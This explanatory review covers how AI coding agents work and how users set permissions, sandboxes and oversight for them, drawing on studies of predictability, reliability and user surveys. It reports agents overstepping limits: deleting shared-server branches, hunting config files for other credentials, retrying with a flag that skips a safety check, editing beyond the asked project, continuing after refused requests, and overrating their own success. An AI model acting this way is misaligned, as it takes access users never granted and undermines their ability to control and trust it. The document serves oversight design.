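# Predicting what AI agents will do, and setting their permissions and oversight

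## What an AI agent is and how people limit and supervise it

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out actions in a loop, with little or no human input between actions. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent can open files, run commands and send messages, then use the results to decide what to do next. Software developers were among the first to use agents heavily. OpenAI offers them an agent called Codex, and Anthropic offers one called Claude Code. Claude Code can also do most other things a person can do by typing commands into a computer.

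Anyone who gives work to an AI agent must first decide what the agent may access or change and how closely to watch it. Both decisions depend on a guess about what the agent will do.

### The agent loop

The model in an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, sends the model its instructions, applies the permission rules, and runs the actions specified in the model's output. Each of these actions on the outside world, such as running a command or editing a file, is a tool call.

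*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent handles a small job. A user asks in one sentence for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project to newcomers. Before the model receives this request, the harness adds a much longer text ahead of it: general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder.

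The harness sends all of this to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call. Here it returns a tool call, a command that prints the contents of README.md. The harness runs the command, adds the call and its output to the end of the text, and sends the whole thing back. The model can then base its next step on the file's contents. This may repeat many times, including a round that writes the diagram, until the model returns a message instead of a tool call. In Bolin's example, the agent uses that message to report that it has added a diagram of the client/server architecture. Control then returns to the user, who complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the loop starts again with the entire earlier exchange placed before the complaint.

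Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is usually the code it has changed on the user's machine, and its closing message only describes that code. The agent, not the user, chooses which commands to run. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks the request "fix the failing tests" into six likely steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The agent chooses which files to open based on the errors, and what to edit based on what it finds in those files. The sequence of actions therefore doesn't exist yet when the user submits the request, so nobody can inspect it in advance.

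### Context and compaction

A model's context is the text it can see when it chooses its next action. In Claude Code, the context holds the conversation so far, the files the agent has read, command output, and the instructions that the harness loads at the start. Only the context and what the model learned in training can guide the action, so a rule in a file the agent never opened has no effect, and neither does a warning the user gave only to a colleague.

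Every model has a limit on how much text it can handle at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens (short pieces of text encoded as numbers). Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with a 200,000-token window. The harness's core instructions take up 4,200 tokens before the user types anything, and each command output and file then adds to the total. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, so a long task can fill the window.

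The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the long context with a shorter summary and the agent continues from that. According to Bolin, users of an early version of Codex had to start compaction themselves, but the current version does it automatically once the number of tokens passes a threshold.

Developers often compact before the window is full, because models become less accurate as the context grows, even when everything relevant is still in it (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Slipstream*). *Slipstream* reports that Anthropic advises compacting at roughly 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. Compaction is therefore routine on long tasks. It is also risky, because the summary has to keep whatever the agent will need later, and nobody knows what that will be when the summary is written. Instructions from early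 in the conversation can be lost.

### Access, permission and intent

People can easily confuse what an agent is able to do, what it is allowed to do, and what the user wanted.

Access is what an agent is able to do, meaning which files, programs, networks and accounts its actions can reach. This access can be broad by default. For example, a user who starts Anthropic's Claude Code in a folder gives it access to that folder and to the terminal, including every command the user could run.

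Permission is narrower and covers only the actions that the harness allows when it applies its rules to each tool call. Intent is what the user wanted, which the user usually puts only partly into words. A user who types "don't publish anything yet" has expressed an intent but hasn't changed the permissions. Anthropic states in its documentation that the harness enforces permission rules, whereas instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do.

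An action can be wrong even when an agent has the access and permission to take it, as in a case Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log. Programmers keep parallel versions of a project in branches, some on their own machines and some on a shared server that colleagues also use. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those.

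The agent had access if the user's machine was already logged in to the server, as programmers' machines commonly are. It had permission if the user, tired of being asked to approve commands, had saved a rule allowing every command of git, the program that manages branches. The harness would then run the deletion without asking. But the user may have meant only the stale branches on their own machine. A check on access or permission could not have caught this, because neither the login nor the rule records which branches the user had in mind.

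The user may never have thought about the server when typing the request. In that case, the user's intent was undecided as well as missing from the rules, and the only way to find it out was to ask the user.

The three can differ in other cases too. In another of Anthropic's cases, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Any it found would have given it access that nobody had decided to give. In a third, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job on a shared cluster whose name looked closest, though that job could have belonged to somebody else.

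### Prompts, rules, reviewers and sandboxes

A permission prompt requires a person to approve or refuse one tool call before it runs. In Claude Code, the prompt shows the command, a short description such as "Run the test suite", and a choice of answers, including one that approves the command and turns off the prompt for commands of that kind.

Picking that answer often creates a standing rule, which allows every action of a given kind, blocks it, or refers it to a person. Anthropic's harness first checks the rules that block actions, then those that refer them to a person, then those that allow them, and it applies the first rule that matches. Because these rules match the wording of a command, a rule against commands that begin with "git push" misses the same command written slightly differently.

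In automated review, a second model takes the person's place and allows or blocks each tool call. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents this as a middle path between constant questions and no checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the agent usually looks for another route after a block, and that the harness goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, and Anthropic has since extended the default to interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

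A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes boundaries that the user sets in advance and the operating system enforces, so that the agent can work inside them while asking fewer questions. The boundaries have to cover both files and the network. Anthropic warns that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out private keys, and that one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox.

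Sandboxes limit what an agent can access, while prompts, rules and automated review control what it has permission to do, although a reviewing model also tries to infer the user's intent from the conversation. Sandboxes vary in coverage, and some restrict less than the name suggests. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, so Anthropic advises against relying on it alone for fully unattended work and suggests also running the agent inside a container or virtual machine. Codex has a similar gap. Bolin notes that its sandbox applies to Codex's own command-running tool, and that tools from outside suppliers must enforce their own limits.

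### Four forms of oversight

A harness supplies these mechanisms, but people decide how to use them and what other oversight to add. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers experienced with coding agents about what they do in practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* sorts their answers into four forms of oversight.

Developers set limits in advance (a priori control) by choosing how much the agent may do by itself, writing a file of base instructions for the project, or listing things the agent must never delete. They also plan with the agent (co-planning), drafting and correcting a plan before any work begins, splitting the task into small pieces, and sometimes writing the crucial lines of code themselves so that the agent has something to follow. While the agent runs, they can read its log of actions and stop it if it goes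 wrong (real-time monitoring). Afterwards, they read the changed code, run tests, and send the agent back to fix what is wrong (post hoc review).

In the branch example, a limit set in advance would be a rule that blocks any deletion on the server. Joint planning would mean reviewing the list of branches the agent planned to delete, and removing some from the list, before the agent changed anything. Claude Code has a mode for this, in which the agent explores and proposes but generally cannot edit the project until the user approves the plan. A developer watching live might notice that the agent was listing the server's branches instead of the local ones, and would have a moment to interrupt it.

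A review afterwards would find the branches already gone. How much it could help then would depend on the action's reversibility, meaning how completely, how easily and for how long someone can undo it. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic notes that these copies can't undo changes to databases, deployments and other remote systems.

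The fourfold division partly reflects the interview questions. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked what people did before, during and after a run, and they describe the division as a useful way to organise the answers, not an exact picture. They disagreed at first about whether advance limits and joint planning were one form or two, and kept them apart because configuring an agent is different from steering it. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The interviews are decent evidence that each form exists, but the researchers do not claim that the list is complete.

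### What a user has to predict

A user who types "clean up old branches" and turns to something else has made four predictions, probably without noticing. Any one of them can be wrong even if the other three are right.

One prediction is about which actions the agent will take. The user needs a rough idea of the kinds of action involved, because someone who expects the agent to list branches and report back will set different limits from someone who expects it to delete them. The user can't foresee every command and rarely needs to; Anthropic advises people to give direction and leave the choice of files and commands to the agent.

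Another question is whether the agent will stay within the task. Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for and that no attacker prompted. In one of Anthropic's examples, a command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager and finds it tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. The agent is pursuing the user's goal, but in a way the user would not have approved.

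The user also predicts that the agent will keep to its instructions. Many instructions are constraints, which cover how the agent should work or what it must not do, rather than what it should produce. An example is "Leave the release branches alone." For this constraint to hold, the sentence must still be in the context when the agent makes its list of branches, which may be hours and several compactions later. The model must then act on it, and the user normally doesn't watch either step.

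The last thing to predict is the downstream consequences of the agent's actions, meaning effects beyond the immediate result, such as the loss of backups along with the disk that held them. Anthropic treats errors here as honest mistakes, distinct from overeagerness. For example, the agent may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own. Users can make the same mistake. Suppose the agent runs the command the user expected, deletes only the branches the user meant, and spares the release branches as instructed. If a colleague's nightly build used one of the deleted branches, the build will still fail, and the request and the agent's context may have contained nothing to suggest that it would.

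## How far an agent's behaviour can be predicted at all

A user who has watched an agent tidy the branches of twenty projects will have some idea of what it will do in the twenty-first. That idea rests mostly on past behaviour, since the user cannot see what inside the model produced its choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much past behaviour can establish about an agent whose surroundings have changed. Its results are theorems about an idealised agent, so applying them to real agents takes some care.

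### What past behaviour can rule out

The idealised agent has an internal causal model, a set of beliefs about what causes what. It always takes the decision that, according to this model, gives the highest utility, which is some measurable result. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent is grounded, which means that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where people have observed it. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and has full records of what it did and what followed, but cannot see its internal model.

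In the familiar environment, the observer can predict this agent by working out from the records which decision gives the best result. This method can fail when conditions change. Many internal models can fit the same records but give different predictions for new conditions, so the records don't show which model the agent has.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in the changed environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. To rule out a decision, the observer must show that some alternative looks better to the agent under every internal model that fits the records. The preference gap between two decisions is the utility the agent expects from one minus the utility it expects from the other. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so the gap runs from −1 to 1.

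Weak predictability would often be enough for setting permissions, as long as it rules out the harmful decision, such as deleting branches on the server.

The paper's running example is a medical agent that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to maximise the number of patients who recover. Take 100 patients, of whom 40 have good blood pressure. Treatment A would cure 20 of those 40, and treatment B would cure all 40. Among the other 60 patients, either treatment would cure 20. B would cure 60 patients in total and A would cure 40, so the agent prescribes B.

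Suppose the agent moves to a clinic where every patient also takes a drug that guarantees good blood pressure. Nothing changes for the original 40. But nobody has seen the other 60 with good blood pressure, and whatever kept theirs poor may also affect how they respond to treatment. The agent might believe that B would now cure none of the 60 and A would cure all of them, for a total of 40 cures with B against 80 with A, a preference gap of −0.4 for B. Or it might believe the reverse, for a total of 100 with B against 20 with A, a gap of +0.8. Both beliefs fit every past observation. Since the gap could be on either side of zero, the observer can't rule out the agent choosing either treatment, even with records on a million more patients of the same kind.

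The result would be different if the new condition had been common before. Suppose 90 of the 100 patients had started with good blood pressure and responded in the same proportions. B would then cure at least 90, and A at most 55 (half of the 90, plus all of the remaining 10), so the observer could rule out A. In this example, the observer can do so whenever more than two thirds of the original patients had good blood pressure.

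Records from several different environments also narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that when the observer knows something about blood pressure will change, but not how, past behaviour rules out nothing, whatever the records contain. Data on the make-up of the new patient population can help, though in their example not enough to exclude either treatment.

These limits restrict what an observer can prove, but still allow good guesses. Someone who thinks the 60 patients will probably respond much as the 40 did would bet on B, and might well be right. But their confidence depends on an added assumption about the patients and the agent, which could be false without any sign of it in the records.

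### How well the assumptions fit language-model agents

Bellot and colleagues require an internal causal model only as a mathematical description that tracks the agent's behaviour. They make no claim about how the system works inside, though they cite growing evidence that language models represent aspects of the world they describe.

The assumption that agents maximise something has some experimental support. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain a dollar if it succeeded or lose a dollar if it failed. The models' choices were close to those that would maximise expected utility given their own estimates of their chances, but those estimates were too high. The experiment therefore supports the assumption about maximising but counts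 against grounding, at least for models' beliefs about their own abilities.

A bigger problem is that the user may not know the agent's goal. Users know what they typed but not what the model's training rewarded, and the agent may be pursuing something that only usually coincides with the request. Bellot and colleagues also consider the case where the medical agent pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the real measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a healthy patient. The lowest possible gap then falls from −0.4 to −0.64 for B and from −0.8 to −0.82 for A. If nobody knows how the two notions relate, both gaps can be as low as −1, and the records don't help predict what the agent will do. Allowing the agent's beliefs to be slightly wrong also widens the range, with lowest gaps of −0.55 for B and −0.88 for A in one calculation. Real agents' imperfections therefore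 further limit how well their behaviour can be predicted.

The theorems cover only what an observer can learn from behaviour. Knowing which factors influence which others narrows the range of possible behaviour, and a reliable way of inspecting the model itself would too. Users can also read the agent's documentation and ask it for a plan. Still, the case in which nothing can be ruled out seems common in practice, because a user who gives an agent a new project usually knows that many things differ from the last one but couldn't list them.

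The idealised agent would also make the same choice whenever it faced the same situation with one best option, which real agents do not always do.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable real agents are in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored the agents on each from 0 to 1.

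Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The researchers ran every task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, the task's outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because people can plan around a task that the agent always fails. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcome consistency, the similarity of the actions taken (both their mix and order), and the steadiness of resource use, such as time and money.

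Robustness measures how well an agent's performance holds up when conditions change. It is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. The altered conditions were faults in the agent's tools, changes in data formats, and requests reworded without changing their meaning.

The agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing each task. The predictability score is one minus the average squared difference between that confidence, as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A rating of 90 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the agent succeeded and 0.81 if it failed.

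The safety score combines how often an agent broke a rule with how bad the violations were. A second language model read the records and graded each violation, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If an agent broke a rule in 10% of tasks with an average weight of 0.5, its safety score would be 1 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. The overall score is the average of the other three scores. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of it because a rare catastrophe would barely change an average.

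"Predictability" here means the agent's ability to recognise when it has failed. An agent could score perfectly even if its user could foresee none of its actions, provided that it correctly judged afterwards whether it had succeeded. Trajectory consistency, the part of the consistency score that compares actions, is closer to what a user deciding on permissions wants to know, but it covers only repeats of the same task.

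The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Over that period, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where the agents have far more ways to do the work.

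The results behind the average were uneven. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their actual success rates more closely, but outcomes still varied widely between runs of the same task. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the request was only reworded.

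The study is limited because it used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and a language model to judge safety. It also minimised randomness in the models' output wherever possible, so agents' behaviour may vary more in ordinary use.

### Whether agents can forecast their own success

Users who can't tell how a task will go might ask the agent, but most of the evidence suggests that its answer will be too optimistic.

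In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked them to estimate how likely each finished solution was to work. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but its true success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded on 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded on 27%.

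A user could correct for steady overconfidence by lowering every estimate, but that works only if the estimates are higher for successes than for failures. The usual test is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 for estimates made after the work, and between 0.53 and 0.64 for estimates made beforehand from the task description and the existing code. With only 100 tasks, the small advantage of the earlier estimates could be chance.

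Asking partway through didn't help much either. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its runs, and it fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs did help. The share of failed solutions that received a confident estimate (70% or more) dropped from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, this instruction just lowered all the estimates by about the same amount.

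Barkan and colleagues found models somewhat better at ranking tasks. On 1,140 short programming problems, every model they tested was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which ones they would solve. On longer tasks with many tool calls, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall. The two studies used different models and prompts, so neither trend is safe to generalise.

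More recent models still overestimate their chances of success. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models to estimate their chances on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a leading model whose weights are public, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points. The two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

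Training can improve these forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating a confidence at each step that matched the outcome of the whole task. On recordings from three simulated environments, AUROC rose from roughly 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of the gain came from using length as a shortcut, because long runs fail more often. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the output did as well or better in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed that effect, the scores were still 0.63 to 0.81. With training on live tasks, the agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task, which is what someone watching a run would want to know.

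All of these forecasts concern success. They don't cover overreach or downstream consequences, either of which can accompany a task that succeeds.

### Training one model to forecast another

A separate model might predict an agent's behaviour better than the agent itself does. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained models called Behavior Forecasters. Each one reads a single run of another model (the question, the model's written reasoning and its answer) and predicts how that model would behave in other runs. One version predicts how likely the model is to give the same answer again, and another predicts how much the answer depends on each part of the question.

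To produce the training data, the researchers ran the target model ten times on each question and ten more times on each version of it with a part removed. They started each forecaster as a copy of the target model and adjusted it until its predictions matched the results. The questions covered mathematics, factual claims and logic.

The forecasts were scored by rank correlation, where 1 means the forecaster ordered the cases exactly right and 0 means its order was unrelated to the truth. When predicting repeated answers for one target model, Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster scored 0.74. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs without special training, scored 0.22 and 0.27. When predicting the effect of removing parts of the question, the forecaster scored 0.65, while the other two scored 0.42 and 0.52. The written reasoning evidently contains clues about a model's future behaviour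 that even strong models miss without special training.

The skill transferred poorly to new kinds of question, a practical case of the changed environment that Bellot and colleagues discuss. A forecaster for a second target, OLMo-3-7B-Think, was trained to predict repeated answers on two of the datasets, then tested on the third without further training. Its correlation was 0.24 when the held-out dataset was factual claims, 0.12 when it was mathematics and 0.005 when it was logic. Some additional training on the new dataset raised all three correlations, but that requires many runs of the target model on the new kind of question.

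The targets were also small models answering questions, with no tools and nothing they could damage. A forecaster of this type needs data from one complete run before it can predict the next. An agent could delete a user's branches during that first run, unless it can do the first run on a copy.

### How small risks add up

A user with an accurate forecast for a single action can still misjudge the risk of a whole task. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of an unwanted action, and the steps are independent. The chance that 500 steps in a row go well is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one unwanted action is about 39%. To bring that below 1%, the risk per step would have to be below about 1 in 50,000.

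Few tests could confirm a rate that low. A user who watched 500 harmless steps would learn very little about the agent's rate, since even an agent with the 0.1% rate will more often than not complete 500 steps without trouble.

The steps of a run are probably not independent, however, because they all draw on the same context. An agent that misreads the request at the start may keep acting on that misreading. If compaction has dropped a constraint, every later step runs without it. Steps also differ in how dangerous they are, since deleting a branch can do more harm than reading a file.

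Test results show the same kind of clustering between tasks. In the experiments by Suvarna and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 42% of single attempts on one benchmark, but it failed 15% of the tasks in all 32 attempts. If every attempt at every task had had an independent 42% chance of success, the model would have solved practically all the tasks at least once. An average can therefore describe a particular task very badly, although unwanted actions may not cluster in the same way as these failures to finish the work.

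If the 0.1% figure is right for every step, the chance of at least one unwanted action in 500 steps can't exceed 50%, however the steps are related. It could be far below the 39% that independent steps would give. Suppose that in 1 run out of 20 the agent has misunderstood something important, so that each step carries a 2% risk, and that the other 19 runs carry no risk. The average risk per step is still 0.1%, but only about 5% of runs contain an unwanted action, with about ten in each.

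The calculation can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes that step 400 is as safe as step 4. Models become less accurate as their context fills up, so a failure rate measured on short tasks may be too low for long ones.

When unwanted actions cluster in the same run, the first can serve as a warning of the others. In the example with one bad run in 20, the first unwanted action would show that the agent had misunderstood the task, and a person who noticed it and stopped the run there would prevent about nine of the ten unwanted actions. But the first action could itself do serious harm, for example by deleting the wrong branches.

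## What people expect of agents: interviews, surveys and judgement tasks

To recognise an agent's first unwanted action and stop the run there, a person needs some idea of what the agent would do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who use agents at work how they form that idea. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 practitioners to see how widely others shared the interviewees' views. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permissions, so only the other 107 answered the questions about them.

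### How well users think they understand agents

In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents do, but 62.6% doubted that agents do what they claim to be doing. The same 115 people answered both questions, so at least 41 gave both answers.

Both answers can be honest, because interviewees said they understood what they could see, such as changed files, logs and the agent's written reasoning, but were much less sure how the tool decides what to do, when it asks for permission, or what happens to their data. For many respondents, "full understanding" probably means being able to follow the agent's work once they can see it. Among respondents, 73.9% review the changes by hand, and 67.0% check the log or the reasoning. But much of this understanding comes after the agent has acted, so it can inform the limits for the next task but not for the current one.

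The interviewees claimed less understanding than the survey respondents, and almost half described theirs as partial or absent. Salerno and colleagues caution that people tend to overrate their understanding of a topic. An interviewer's follow-up questions may also expose gaps that a survey misses.

Agents had surprised several interviewees. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace, asked it to change one project, and found that it had changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files and edited the README. Both agents stayed within their permissions. A third interviewee refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. Codex eventually stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals.

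The survey does not show how common such surprises are, because the researchers dropped a question about unexpected behaviour when its fixed answers felt too restrictive.

### Cues that stand in for a forecast

People facing a permission prompt rarely work out everything the command will do. The practitioners instead relied on a few features they could judge quickly.

| Cue | What survey respondents reported |
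|---|---|
| Scope | 81.3% are more willing to grant access with clear bounds |
| Risk | 98.1% are more willing to grant read-only access; 69.2% are less willing to allow deletion |
| Fit with the task | 67.3% are less willing to grant a request that doesn't match the task |
| Familiarity | 57.0% are more willing when they trust the tool or its vendor; 63.6% check unexpected requests more carefully |
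| Environment | 82.2% are more willing when the agent runs in a controlled or isolated environment |

Scope and environment are sensible cues because they require little prediction. A user who confines an agent to one folder doesn't need to know what it will do there, as long as the limit holds and the user could accept losing anything in the folder.

Judging a prompt by its risk or its fit with the request requires a rough prediction of what the action will do, which can miss what matters. If a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", a prompt to delete branches fits the request perfectly, so the fit cue favours approval even if the branches are on the shared server. The risk cue would help more, since 76.6% of respondents look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but the user would still have to notice where the branches were. Salerno and colleagues recommend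 that prompts show whether and how an action can be undone, because two deletions can look alike but do very different amounts of harm.

Familiarity is the least reliable of the five. People who rely on it predict from past behaviour, which Bellot and colleagues showed can fail when conditions change. Familiarity also makes people less attentive, so they might miss a change. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests repeatedly. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about requests over time.

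The same considerations affect how closely people watch an agent. Most respondents (70.1%) pay more attention when a task is important or risky, and 31.8% pay less once the agent has done well several times. Deadlines can also reduce how much people check. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, read none of the generated code, and shipped it after a test.

### Things users say they would never allow

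Many respondents said they would refuse certain requests whatever the circumstances: 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data, 58.9% to email or other personal information, and 56.1% to root, which gives full control of the machine. Only 23.4% would never allow deletion, perhaps because backups and version control can make it reversible.

Someone who always refuses to grant a permission, such as root access, doesn't have to predict what an agent would do with it. But the refusal protects them only if the harness prompts them for approval or a technical limit enforces it.

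Self-reports like these are good evidence of people's reasons and of where they want the boundaries, but weaker evidence of what they do. Of the 107 respondents, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, so at least 24 people claimed close attention without claiming careful reading. A third said they skim requests, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. Some of those who said they read carefully may be exaggerating. Usage records show that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts, but not how many they read. Only an experiment can settle whether careful readers would catch a dangerous command.

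The percentages also come from volunteers recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums. Salerno and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong experiences or opinions may be overrepresented.

### Where first-time users' picture of an agent fails

Watching people use an agent gives more direct evidence than asking them about it later. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) had 31 people think aloud while they used OpenAI's Operator or Manus, two agents that could search the web and operate a computer. None had used an agent before, though most used other generative AI tools daily. Each person attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, preparing slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They had 20 minutes for each task.

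Many participants didn't know how much work a request would set off. Shome and colleagues call the resulting hesitation "prompt gambling". Some people tried to stay in control by asking for only the first step, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote long, detailed requests because they felt everything depended on getting the first one right. One participant underestimated the agent, assuming it would need source material for the slides when it could do the research itself.

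Participants also misjudged how the agent would work and what they would have to do themselves. When making slides, Operator repeatedly prompted users to "Take Over" so that they could sign in to Google Slides and then hand control back. Some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. Another participant was surprised that Manus built slides in HTML, the language of web pages. People who expected ordinary presentation software and couldn't read code had little chance of spotting a mistake while the agent worked.

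Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error. Operator usually froze without showing an error message, and many users didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Those who noticed the lack of progress blamed incompatible websites, their own security settings or their own mistakes. They kept rewording their requests until the interviewer stepped in.

Even so, participants' average scores on a standard usability questionnaire fell between "good" and "excellent" for most combinations of task and agent. Satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that users can predict or supervise an agent.

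The researchers chose simple tasks that they knew the agents could do, and the participants were complete beginners. Experience would presumably correct some of their misunderstandings, such as what "Take Over" means, but it may not correct all of them, since the practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied had used agents at work and were still surprised by them. OpenAI has since merged Operator into another product, so the specific faults may be gone.

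### Overestimating what an AI can do

People may make some mistakes about agents because they judge AI in general differently from how they judge other people. In a 2024 doctoral thesis, *Human Mental Models of Self, Others, and AI Agents*, Kumar concluded that people judge another human's ability accurately but consistently overestimate an AI's ability on the same task. This conclusion draws on more than one experiment. In work by Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers, participants classified images and estimated their own scores and another person's. Kumar notes that the evidence about AI comes from a paper by Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*.

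Kelly and colleagues asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and how many another contestant had. The researchers told some participants that the contestant was a person and others that it was an AI system. They chose AI systems whose accuracy on each topic roughly matched that of the human contestants.

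The third of participants who never saw any scores rated the AI, on average, 3.0 points out of 12 above themselves and the other person 0.8 points above. The rest saw the true scores after each set and made most of their adjustments within the first four to six sets. After all 16 sets, they still rated AI systems above equally accurate people, by about 0.6 points for the more accurate systems and about 0.2 points for the less accurate ones.

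These results support the claim that people overrate AI relative to humans, but Kumar is too generous in calling the judgements about humans accurate. Participants who saw no scores thought, on average, that a stranger had beaten them. A typical stranger can't have beaten a typical participant, so they had misjudged the other people, themselves, or both.

The size of the error probably doesn't carry over to current agents, because Kelly and colleagues used older language models that answered questions and took no actions. Someone who expects a high trivia score from an AI today would probably be right. The way participants reasoned may carry over better. They expected an AI's scores on different topics to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. Kumar also reports that people overestimated the AI most when they thought they had done badly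 themselves. If the same holds for agents, users will overestimate them most on the work they themselves are worst at, which they may also be keen to hand over and poorly placed to check.

*Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) describes a related experiment with standardised mathematics questions. A person who solves a hard problem can usually solve easier ones, and a person who fails an easy problem will probably fail harder ones. Participants expected the same of AI, a habit the paper calls "performance anthropomorphism", but the AI's performance was unrelated to how difficult humans found the questions.

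A user of a coding agent could easily make the same inference. After watching the agent fix a bug that no one on the team could fix, the user might stop checking how it deletes old files, because deleting files is easy for a person. Fixing the bug is weak evidence that the agent can delete files correctly, and weaker evidence that it will delete only the files the user meant it to, since that isn't a question of ability.

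The trivia results suggest that feedback helps, since seeing true scores removed most of the gap between ratings of AI and ratings of people. Users of agents seldom get feedback as clear as a score out of 12, and participants in Shome and colleagues' study sometimes didn't notice that the agent had stopped working.

### Predicting what users will permit

Another approach is to have software predict the user's choices so that the agent asks less often. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 205 people who imagined they were training a personal assistant. Each participant considered 20 requests, such as booking a trip, and decided whether the assistant could share specific data with specific tools. They could choose to always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share.

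How often participants chose "always share" depended on the subject of the request and on the tool. They chose it for 55.6% of decisions about entertainment but 22.2% of those about finance. Within travel, they chose it for 43.9% of decisions involving a calendar but 17.8% of those involving cloud storage, which in these scenarios held documents such as passport scans.

The sensitivity of the data also influenced participants' decisions. They withheld social security numbers in 46.3% of cases where the task needed them. They were careless with data that seemed harmless, sharing the name of a work chat space in 88.9% of cases although the task didn't need it. Participants shared too much far more often than too little. No participant made the appropriate choice for every piece of data.

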